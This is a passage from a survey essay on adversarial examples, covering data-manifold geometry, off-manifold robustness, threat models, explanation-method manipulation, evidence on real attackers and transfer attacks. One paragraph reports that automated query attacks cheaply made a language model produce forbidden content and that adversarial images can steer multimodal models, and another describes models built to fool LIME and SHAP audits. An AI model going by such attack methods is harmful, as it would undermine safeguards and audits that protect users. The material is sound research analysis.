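q_y(x₁) · g(x₂),

where q_y is the blurred distribution of the class along the axis and g is the bell curve of the vertical noise. Both classes have the same g, so it cancels:

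p(B | x) = q_B(x₁) / (q_A(x₁) + q_B(x₁)).

The height x₂ cancels out, so if the two classes are mirror images of each other, the best classifier for the noisy data predicts B exactly when x₁ > 0. The rule that predicts B when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0 agrees with this classifier on every clean data point, but any noise, however weak, makes it suboptimal because it depends on x₂, the direction leading off the manifold. The same cancellation occurs in any number of dimensions when the classes share one flat subspace.

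This answer depends on the noise model. If class-B images picked up noise only in the upward direction, x₂ would carry information about the class, and the best classifier would use it. The correct label therefore comes from the assumption that the noise is unrelated to the class, not from the data. But that assumption is weak, and it gives the same label that people do.

The argument is also limited to a thin layer around the manifold, because it appeals to human judgement, and a person would refuse to classify an image of pure static even though the formula assigns it a class. Even within the norm ball, a perturbation can change the true label of a few images.

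### Relative off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues turned the idea of ignoring off-manifold directions into a quantity that one can measure. Let f(x) be the network's output for one class, u a random Gaussian perturbation, and u_off = (I − P)u its normal part, where P projects onto the tangent space as before. The network is ρ-off-manifold robust at x if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

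A small ρ means that little of the network's response to noise comes from the part that leaves the manifold.

The team proved that for very small noise this is the same as a statement about gradients. For small u, the change in output is roughly ⟨∇f, u⟩. If each component of u has variance σ², the expected square of this is σ²‖∇f‖². When only the normal part of the noise acts, the expected square is σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖². The σ² cancels in the ratio, which leaves

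‖(I − P)∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A network is therefore robust off the manifold, in this relative sense, exactly when its gradients lie along it.

In the plane, the classifier based on x₁ has gradient (1, 0) and a ratio of 0, and the one based on x₁ + 2x₂ has gradient (1, 2) and a ratio of 4/5. On CIFAR-10, a gradient in a random direction would have a ratio of about 0.99 if the intrinsic dimension is 30.

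This explains why the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers look meaningful when plotted as images. An ordinary classifier's gradient looks like static, while a robust classifier's gradient highlights the outline and features of the object. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to gradients that lie along what they call the signal manifold, which keeps only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If the task is to tell cats from dogs against unrelated backgrounds, for example, the background varies between photographs and so belongs to the data manifold, but the best classifier does not need to respond to it.

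The proof of their theorem that a Bayes-optimal classifier has such gradients assumes that the gradient of each class's density lies along the manifold, which fails if the classes sit on separate sheets. For example, if class A lies on the line x₂ = 0 and class B on the parallel line x₂ = 1, with the same spread along each, the best classifier predicts B when x₂ > ½. Its gradient is entirely perpendicular to the data, so its ratio is 1, the worst possible. The classifier still tolerates any vertical step shorter than ½, which the ratio doesn't reflect because it compares only directions, not the distance an attacker has to move a point.

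### How much robustness is too much?

Common methods of robust training penalise sensitivity in all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why they should favour off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradient-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖∇f‖² to the training loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖P∇f‖² + λ‖(I − P)∇f‖².

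The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that slope too far raises its error. Removing the slope off the manifold does not raise the training loss. If this is right, training should first flatten the network off the manifold, and further flattening should reduce accuracy.

The team tested this with ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using gradient-norm regularisation, a smoothness penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, perturbed images by a fixed amount along it or perpendicular to it, and measured how far the network's outputs moved. Three regimes appeared:

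- With weak robustness, the network is accurate but reacts more to random changes off the manifold than to equally large ones along it.
- With Bayes-aligned robustness, the network is still accurate, and its sensitivity off the manifold has dropped below its sensitivity along it, which has hardly changed.
- With excessive robustness, the network has become insensitive along the manifold as well, and its accuracy falls steeply.

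To measure how closely the gradients resembled natural image structure, the team compared them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable for its class. As robust training got stronger, the similarity rose, peaked in the middle regime, and then declined.

These results refine the full-robustness view. A classifier should ignore small steps away from the manifold but not steps along it, because these can change what the picture shows. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that standard robustness benchmarks need rethinking because they don't distinguish between these two kinds of steps. As a guide, they suggest that a network should be no more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

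The experiments, however, used random perturbations, which are much weaker than attacks. In the small-step approximation, the worst off-manifold perturbation of length ε changes the output by ε‖(I − P)∇f‖, while a random one of the same length typically changes it by a factor of √(D − d) less. For CIFAR-10 with d = 30, that factor is about 55. A network in the Bayes-aligned regime could therefore withstand random off-manifold noise and still fail under attack. The paper also acknowledges that it has no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

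### Does failure reveal a different concept?

The argument about concepts is that if a network has learned what a dog is, it should not label a picture a truck after a change that leaves the dog plainly visible, even if it was not trained to handle such changes. If it does, its "dog" class apparently covers a different set of images from the human concept, though the two agree on ordinary photographs.

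*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that are aberrations of one classifier and do not reflect any intrinsic property of the data. Such an error shows that training left the classifier's output poorly constrained at that point, but not necessarily that the network has organised the world in an alien way. Two networks could learn everything there is to learn from the photographs and differ only in such aberrations. Stutz and colleagues found that pixel attacks succeed almost equally often on good and bad letter classifiers, which also suggests that vulnerability to these attacks can be separate from how well a network has learned the data.

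This is partly a dispute over the word "concept". The two networks have the same concept if a concept is a rule for natural images, but different ones if it is the set of all possible images a network would accept. Salvatore and colleagues use the second definition and try to measure how far a network's concept departs from the human one.

### The size of a network's "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of inputs to which it confidently assigns that class:

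PM = { x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

Despite the name, this set need not be a manifold. To sample from it, they ran their gradient ascent from random noise up to a million times. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images,

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d_PR equals k.

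| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, inputs the network accepts | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | above 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | above 130,000 | about 20 |

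CLIP is a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. A nearest-neighbour estimate on CIFAR-10 gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard network, compared with about 20 for natural images.

The team infers an "exponential misalignment" from these numbers. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. If this is why small perturbations fool networks, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random points should lie further from those manifolds.

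Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, none of which was trained to have low-dimensional classes. As the participation ratio fell, robust accuracy rose, and the squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold grew from almost zero to about 600. Most samples still looked like noise, even for robust networks. But in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimension, between 80 and 140, were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

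### What the dimension estimates measure

A blog reanalysis, published with code, found that the estimates depend heavily on the starting image. When the blogger started the gradient ascent from images of a single colour instead of noise, the participation ratio for the network's perceptual manifold dropped to about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate to about 13. The blogger doesn't think these figures are correct either, and argues that the method mostly reflects how the samples are constructed.

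The paper's own results suggest that samples from standard networks get their dimension from the noise they started from, because they stay very close to it and their frequency spectrum is as flat as that of white noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 reported for the network. Images of a single colour differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, which would explain the blogger's figure of 3. CLIP's results also fit this explanation, because a prompt of meaningless letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

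The remaining finding is that a small perturbation to almost any noise image can make a standard network confidently classify it as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues also started from natural images and found slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with those from noise, so this finding does not depend on the starting point. But it comes close to restating that the network is vulnerable to attack.

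For the same reason, the measurement itself may produce part of the correlation with robust accuracy. A robust network's output changes slowly, so the ascent has to move the input further, which replaces more of the starting noise with patterns from the network. The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to this effect. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% probability to the test images they classify correctly, so their perceptual manifolds exclude most of those images, and the ascent has to reach a higher probability than most of them receive.

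The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes collections of natural photographs, not everything that a person would call a cat. A cat with faint noise on every pixel is still recognisable as a cat. Since that noise can point in any direction, the set of images that people recognise strictly has the full 3,072 dimensions. When the blogger added noise that left the subject recognisable, both estimators gave about 250 dimensions. This matches the figure for the most robust networks, but the match is weak evidence because the blogger chose the noise. The argument that slightly perturbed images have correct labels itself implies that a perfect classifier's "cat" region contains a small ball around every cat image, and so is full-dimensional.

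Dimension is also different from volume. The million sampled images are a finite set with zero volume, yet their participation ratio is 3,060. A web of thin tubes could pass close to every photograph and still occupy a tiny part of the space. The two classifiers in the plane show that even volume does not determine robustness. In both, the class B region is two-dimensional and covers exactly half of any disc centred on the origin, but the tilted classifier's boundary passes much closer to the data.

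Salvatore and colleagues do connect dimension to distance in a simplified model, in which the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term depends only on dimension and is 2 for d = 3,060. The second depends on the ellipsoid's size. With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a standard network's "cat" region, the squared distance in their simulation fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The largest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3. High dimension alone therefore does not bring the region within an attacker's reach in this model.

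Earlier work by two members of the same team raises a more serious difficulty. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the same kind of region differently. They started with a training image from another class, took a random k-dimensional flat slice through it, and searched the slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class with 50% probability. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet once their dimensions add up to D, so if the search begins to succeed at k, the region's effective dimension is about D − k. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class, and the choice of starting image made no difference. This supports the claim that the regions are high-dimensional and avoids the problem with starting noise.

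But Fort and colleagues found that better networks had higher-dimensional regions. Dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and fell when the team trained networks on random labels. Networks that coped better with Gaussian noise, or with 15 common kinds of image corruption, also had higher-dimensional regions. Only ensembles, which average several networks, combined better performance with lower dimension. These tests did not include adversarial attacks, so the result does not directly contradict the 2026 correlation, but it counts against the broader idea that a network becomes more human-like as its classes lose dimensions. The 2026 paper does not cite this result.

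An intermediate network in the newer study supports the same conclusion. It reached 43.21% robust accuracy even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. The title's claim that solving adversarial examples "requires" solving exponential misalignment goes beyond this evidence. The recognisable horses and dogs are probably better evidence for the argument about concepts than the dimension estimates are, because they show directly that a very robust network's concept of a horse can resemble a person's.

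### Trouble without an attacker

Off-manifold behaviour causes errors in explanation methods even when nobody is trying to fool the network. Many of these methods estimate how much each part of an input mattered by removing it and measuring how the output changes. Removal produces inputs that do not occur naturally, such as a photograph with a grey patch or a sentence full of gaps. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, typically replaces the removed values with values from other examples, so it may run a loan model on a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the model's outputs on such inputs as extrapolation.

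Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain how measuring a word's importance by removing it misleads. For a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, the method replaces a word with a blank marker and subtracts the new output from the old. The blank never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's choices. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the blank 50% and the other 90%. The word's importance is 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about it.

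Their remedy resembles the noise training that worked for Kindermans and Staats. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that had the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. The models became much more robust to incomplete texts, and accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of just 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

These inputs lie far from the data, though, so correctness inside a small norm ball would not help with them. It is also less clear that they have a correct label. A person can name the dog in a faintly noisy photograph but may be unable to tell from one word in twenty whether a review was positive.

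Gradient-based explanations can mislead even at the data points, because natural data do not determine the gradient's component normal to the manifold. For the classifier x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, the gradient (1, 2) suggests that x₂ matters twice as much as x₁, although x₂ is zero for every data point. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can manipulate explanations by changing the normal component, and proposes projecting them onto the tangent space, which turns (1, 2) into (1, 0) in the example. The paper notes that estimating the tangent space is difficult and computationally intensive for large images.

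A dishonest model builder can exploit the same gap to get misleading explanations from SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of an input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate on real inputs but give innocuous outputs on the unnatural ones these methods generate. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) found that two metrics for judging explanation quality also give misleading results on such models, because the metrics perturb inputs.

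When the builder is honest, retraining the model is one fix, but an auditor can also change the method so that it queries the model only on natural inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that generating realistic inputs takes a second model, which someone also has to check. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) adds that modelling the data distribution is harder than learning a decision boundary. If the builder is dishonest, though, the auditor has little choice but to change the method, because the builder doesn't want the model to behave consistently off the manifold and the discrimination is visible only on real inputs.

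## The case that the attacker's real options should set the target

On the threat-model view, a developer should first write down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and then require correct answers on the inputs such an attacker could submit. Some of those inputs lie on the data manifold and others far from it, and few look like a random test image with invisible noise. On this view, geometry alone cannot settle which points near a natural image a classifier must get right.

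### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defence research studied attacker-defender games that matched no specific security concern. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as a natural image. In their threat models, they specify whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, whether the attacker can inspect the network or only query it, and whether the defender can respond to attacks already seen. They also distinguish five cases according to what the attacker can submit.

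| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given natural input, with changes nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that beats a face-recognition blacklist while guards watch |
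| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| No constraint | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The standard test, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε, comes closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty defence papers. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Subtlety often helps attackers, because they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. Someone pirating a boxing match, for example, can crop the video oddly because viewers will put up with it.

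The limits on the attacker in these five cases don't match the boundary of the data manifold. A disguise that passes for an ordinary face gives the camera a natural-looking image on or near the manifold. A phone thief can show the camera anything, including images far from the manifold. A network that is right only on the manifold therefore leaves the phone vulnerable, and one that is right only within a small ball around each test image may fail in both situations.

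### Cheaper ways to cause the same harm

Suppose an attacker can reach a goal in n ways, with costs c₁ to cₙ. A sensible attacker pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Robust training raises the cost of small perturbations. This does nothing for security if another route was already cheaper.

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and always hides it. Papers on adversarial defences often cite a subtle perturbation of the sign as the threat, but that takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual system. In the physical tests that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the altered signs were far from subtle. Designers of self-driving cars also have to handle missing signs, because wind blows them down. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, concluded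 that attacks to hide objects from military AI are hard to design and deploy, and that older methods are often cheaper and more effective.

An attacker who can submit many inputs can also skip the perturbation and wait for an ordinary mistake. Many of the defences that Gilmer's team reviewed made ordinary mistakes more common, so whether they help depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, a network's overall accuracy is

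(1 − q) · a + q · r,

where a is its accuracy on clean inputs and r its accuracy under attack. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a clean accuracy of about 100%, and one can assume that r is 0 for them. The robust network in that paper has a = 93.68% and r = 73.71%. The two break even at q = 6.32 / (6.32 + 73.71), or about 8%. If fewer than 8% of inputs come from attackers, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which a bank or a hospital would not.

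### What the norm ball leaves out

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person. But if the picture shows a white shape on a black background, the shift changes some pixel values by the full 255 brightness steps, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight. Rotations and new photographs of the same object also far exceed this limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists rotations and shifts among the known ways to fool image classifiers, along with trying inputs that seem likely to be misclassified.

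Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a defence against small perturbations would help with larger ones. They used the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They imagined someone trying to get intimate pictures of another person past a social network's filter. The attacker must keep the person recognisable but can change the background freely. To simulate this, they changed only the background pixels of MNIST digits, by any amount, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, needed no knowledge of the network and succeeded within six tries half the time.

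The filter's mistakes on images with altered backgrounds still matter to someone who depends on it, even if they are excusable on the artefact view because such images lie off the manifold.

Other failures outside the ball need no attacker. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats natural variation as a separate problem from small perturbations. In outline, the training procedure replaces x + δ with the output of a model G that changes something like the weather or the lighting:

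min over w of Σₙ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(G(xₙ, δ); w), yₙ) ],

where δ now sets the kind and amount of variation and Δ is the range to prepare for. If G produces realistic images, this training works along the manifold, much like Stutz and colleagues' latent attacks on letters. The developer chooses Δ from the conditions that the system will meet, such as snow or fog for a car. For this purpose the threat-model view and the artefact view ask for nearly the same thing.

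### Images in the ball that show something else

A norm ball can also be too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance attacks, which change what people see in an image while the network keeps its old answer. One example turns an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Standard robust accuracy counts the network's unchanged answer as a success.

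Their L∞ experiments allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.4, a white pixel can fall to 0.6 and a black one can rise to 0.4, which is enough to fade one digit and sketch another. A program produced 100 images at each setting, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people labelled the images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

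| Largest change per pixel | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The team tested these images on a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the program's 100 images with changes of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change makes people see a different digit.

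Robust training made this problem worse. On images where the attack succeeded with changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. These figures come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained against larger perturbations did worse on invariance attacks. Even a network trained against perturbations below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. This resembles the excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues later described on CIFAR-10, in which a network stops responding to changes along the manifold.

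Such a network can still score 99% on clean digits, which the team attributes to MNIST being unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small perturbations can't change that number much. A network can rely on such clues because the dataset contains no digits on which they would clearly fail. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, though the robust networks still did worse on invariance attacks than the undefended one.

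Shrinking the ball does not fully solve the problem. Some images with the same label as x, such as a shifted copy, lie further from x than the nearest image with a different label. A ball small enough to exclude the differently labelled image therefore also excludes these harmless changes. A better measure of distance would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

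### How people do on attacked photographs

Even at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, about a tenth of the smaller MNIST limit, an attack can change which class people see in an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that its best network got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each one. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class.

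The people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The paper's scaling laws, which extrapolate from hundreds of training runs, also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

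The human estimate is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they also made mistakes on the clean versions of these images, so some images were probably ambiguous before the attack. But the count of 727 could also miss many invalid images, because the raters saw only images that had fooled the network. A ball may contain an image of another class that the network still gives its old label, as on MNIST, and the benchmark would count that as a success.

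At 8/255, the ball is slightly too large for CIFAR-10, even though it excludes a one-pixel shift. Larger limits are worse. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, yet some defences were designed for robustness at 32/255.

### What attackers have done so far

If the attacker's options should set the target, we need evidence of what attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also studied data from a security company's working phishing detector, which looks for websites that imitate real brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. Most of these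 pages differed from everything in the training data. The team found decades-old tricks among the few others it examined closely.

The experts saw only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so they would have missed any phishing page that a perturbation had led the detector to confidently label harmless. An invisible attack is also unlikely to end up in a database of reported incidents. The team's own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

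A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of this problem by starting from pages already reported as phishing. The researchers ran seven detectors on 451,514 such pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the evasions were visible, such as a missing logo or one in different colours. One detector caught 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones. Small perturbations that the researchers added to logos also evaded detection, and they carried over from one detector to another. Phishers could use such perturbations, but they often succeed without them.

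Attackers have limited options partly because a classifier is usually one component of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which early layers of the system block attacks that need many queries, and few messages reach the deep network at the end. Senders also get no immediate response to learn from. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied solely on their knowledge of the subject, and the winning team needed only 320 queries.

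Some kinds of data also limit how far an attacker can leave the manifold. A picture file can hold any grid of pixel values, but a network intrusion detector works with measurements of real traffic. The average packet size must equal total bytes divided by the number of packets, so an attacker can't change one of the three alone. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites such constraints, along with attackers' lack of access to the model, as reasons why gradient attacks on these detectors are impractical. It also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but that claim comes from Apruzzese's team, so it is not independent confirmation.

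In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on production systems within three years, but he still expected most security to depend on conventional measures such as sound software. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry most about model theft and tampering with training data (poisoning), while most research concerns inputs that evade a trained model.

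An attacker who computes no gradients may still use small perturbations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. A lack of evidence that attackers use gradients is therefore only weak evidence that they won't search for small changes by trial and error.

Language models allow a direct comparison of what different attacks require. In tests that Robey reports, an automated method that only sends queries got a model to produce forbidden content in 34 seconds on average, for about three cents. A gradient-based method needed specialised hardware and access to the model's weights. Many language models now accept pictures, and by 2023 researchers had shown that adversarial images can control what such models do. Gilmer's questions apply here too. If a model reads pictures from websites and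 no person looks at them, the attacker can choose the whole picture and has no reason to hide the change. Imperceptible perturbations become useful when a person checks the same picture and the attacker has to start from one that looks innocent.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

An attacker without access to a network can attack a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also fools the target. Whether this works may depend on whether the perturbation leaves the manifold. Suppose the surrogate is the earlier classifier, which predicts class B when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, and the target predicts B when x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, which is also right on all natural data. The step (0.1, 0.2) from the class-A point (−0.3, 0) fools the surrogate, but it lowers the target's score from −0.3 to −0.6, further toward the correct class. A step of 0.35 along the x₁ axis raises both scores to 0.05, so it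 would fool both networks, provided that the true label stays A.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that leaving the manifold limits real attacks. Different networks, they say, roughly agree near the manifold and diverge away from it, so the off-manifold part of a perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate network. Their method adds a better starting point and a step meant to pull the attack back towards the manifold. In tests on ImageNet pictures with twelve target networks, the full method raised the average success rate from 22.5% to 39.3%. For the simplest attack, the manifold step alone raised it from 15.2% to 20.2%.

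The experiments support the geometric explanation only indirectly. By default, the manifold step resizes the image, which removes fine detail but doesn't turn an unnatural picture into a natural one. The method also applies this step only when it queries the surrogate, so the final perturbation can still point away from the manifold. Replacing the resizing with a generative model, which should come closer to a real projection, added another four or five percentage points in some cases. This gain fits the geometric explanation somewhat better, but generative models also remove fine detail. A direct test would split finished perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and try each on unseen networks.

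If the claim is right, keeping a network's weights secret protects it more against off-manifold attacks than against on-manifold ones, so a developer who does this should worry relatively more about on-manifold errors. But the protection is far from complete. Even the simplest attack, built on one convolutional network, fooled a similar network 37.5% of the time, though it fooled a transformer, which has a different design, only 5.6% of the time. If perturbations mostly leave the manifold, as they did for letters, then similar networks must share some of their off-manifold behaviour, so that behaviour can't all be arbitrary extrapolation. An attacker may also get more than one try. At a success rate of 15.2%, ten independent attempts have about an 81% chance of producing at least one success.

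### What an unsolved toy problem can show

Defenders of the norm ball can accept much of this criticism. Gilmer and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced the measure intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. One of those researchers, Ian Goodfellow, co-authored the 2018 critique but recorded his dissent in it. He thinks that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something about deep networks, even without a security application. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks* suggests that the measure is also popular because one short equation defines it and nobody needs expertise in a particular application to use it.

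There is also a logical argument for the toy problem. Let A be a set of allowed inputs and S a larger set that contains A. A network that is correct on all of S is correct on all of A, so

robust accuracy over S ≤ robust accuracy over A.

An attacker who may change a picture in any way that preserves its content may also change it slightly, so a network that fails on slight changes is not robust to that attacker. This holds only if the attacker can deliver the slight change, which is doubtful for a street sign seen through a car's camera. A good score on slight changes is much weaker evidence that a network is robust, as the MNIST defence with 0% accuracy on altered backgrounds illustrates.

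Changed labels don't fully explain the networks' errors either. When the CIFAR-10 team removed the 727 images that no longer fit their original labels, its best network scored 79.49% on the rest, while people would score an estimated 96.46%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the attack targeted the network and not them. Still, one of the most robust networks of 2024 misclassifies about one in five of the remaining images, on a small, simple dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* warns on this basis that making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

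The hope that solutions would carry over has held up less well. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly on the norm-ball measure, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threats. Tramèr's results show that such training can also do harm. A small norm ball is therefore more useful for finding failures than as a training objective. Carlini (2021), whose slides urge researchers to attack and defend real systems, took a similar position on defences, saying "I don't care if a defense is robust" and that what mattered was whether people learned something new from it.

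## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

There would be little point in demanding robustness, on or off the data manifold, if geometry alone forced every classifier to fail close to most natural images. Several correct theorems from 2018 reach a similar conclusion, but they assume either that the classifier already makes some mistakes or that the data fill the input space far more evenly than photographs do.

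### Concentration of measure

Concentration of measure is the tendency, in many high-dimensional spaces, for almost all points to lie close to any set that is not tiny. For example, extending the northern half of a globe of radius 1 southwards by 0.1 along the surface increases its coverage from 50% to 55% of the globe. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, extending a hemisphere by the same distance makes it cover more than 99.9999% of the surface.

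The squared coordinates of a point on this sphere add up to 1, so in n dimensions each averages 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.018 for n = 3,072. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. Extending a hemisphere by 0.1 past the equator therefore covers nearly all of the sphere.

Other sets of the same size grow at least as fast. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least boundary for their size. If a set covers at least half the sphere, extending it by ε in every direction makes it cover at least

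1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface.

To apply this to a classifier, suppose it labels no more than half the sphere "cat". The points it does not label "cat" then cover at least half the sphere, so almost every point on the sphere is within a short step of one of them. The "cat" points whose label such a step cannot change therefore fill only a tiny part of the sphere, however the classifier works. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists similar results for balls and cubes.

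All of this concerns points drawn evenly from the whole space. A class of photographs could sit entirely inside the tiny safe part.

### Errors on concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied data whose distribution they knew exactly. The points in one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and those in the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on.

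Let E be the points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, μ the share of the sphere that they cover, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point of E. The theorem says that, for any model with an error rate of up to one half, d(E) is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

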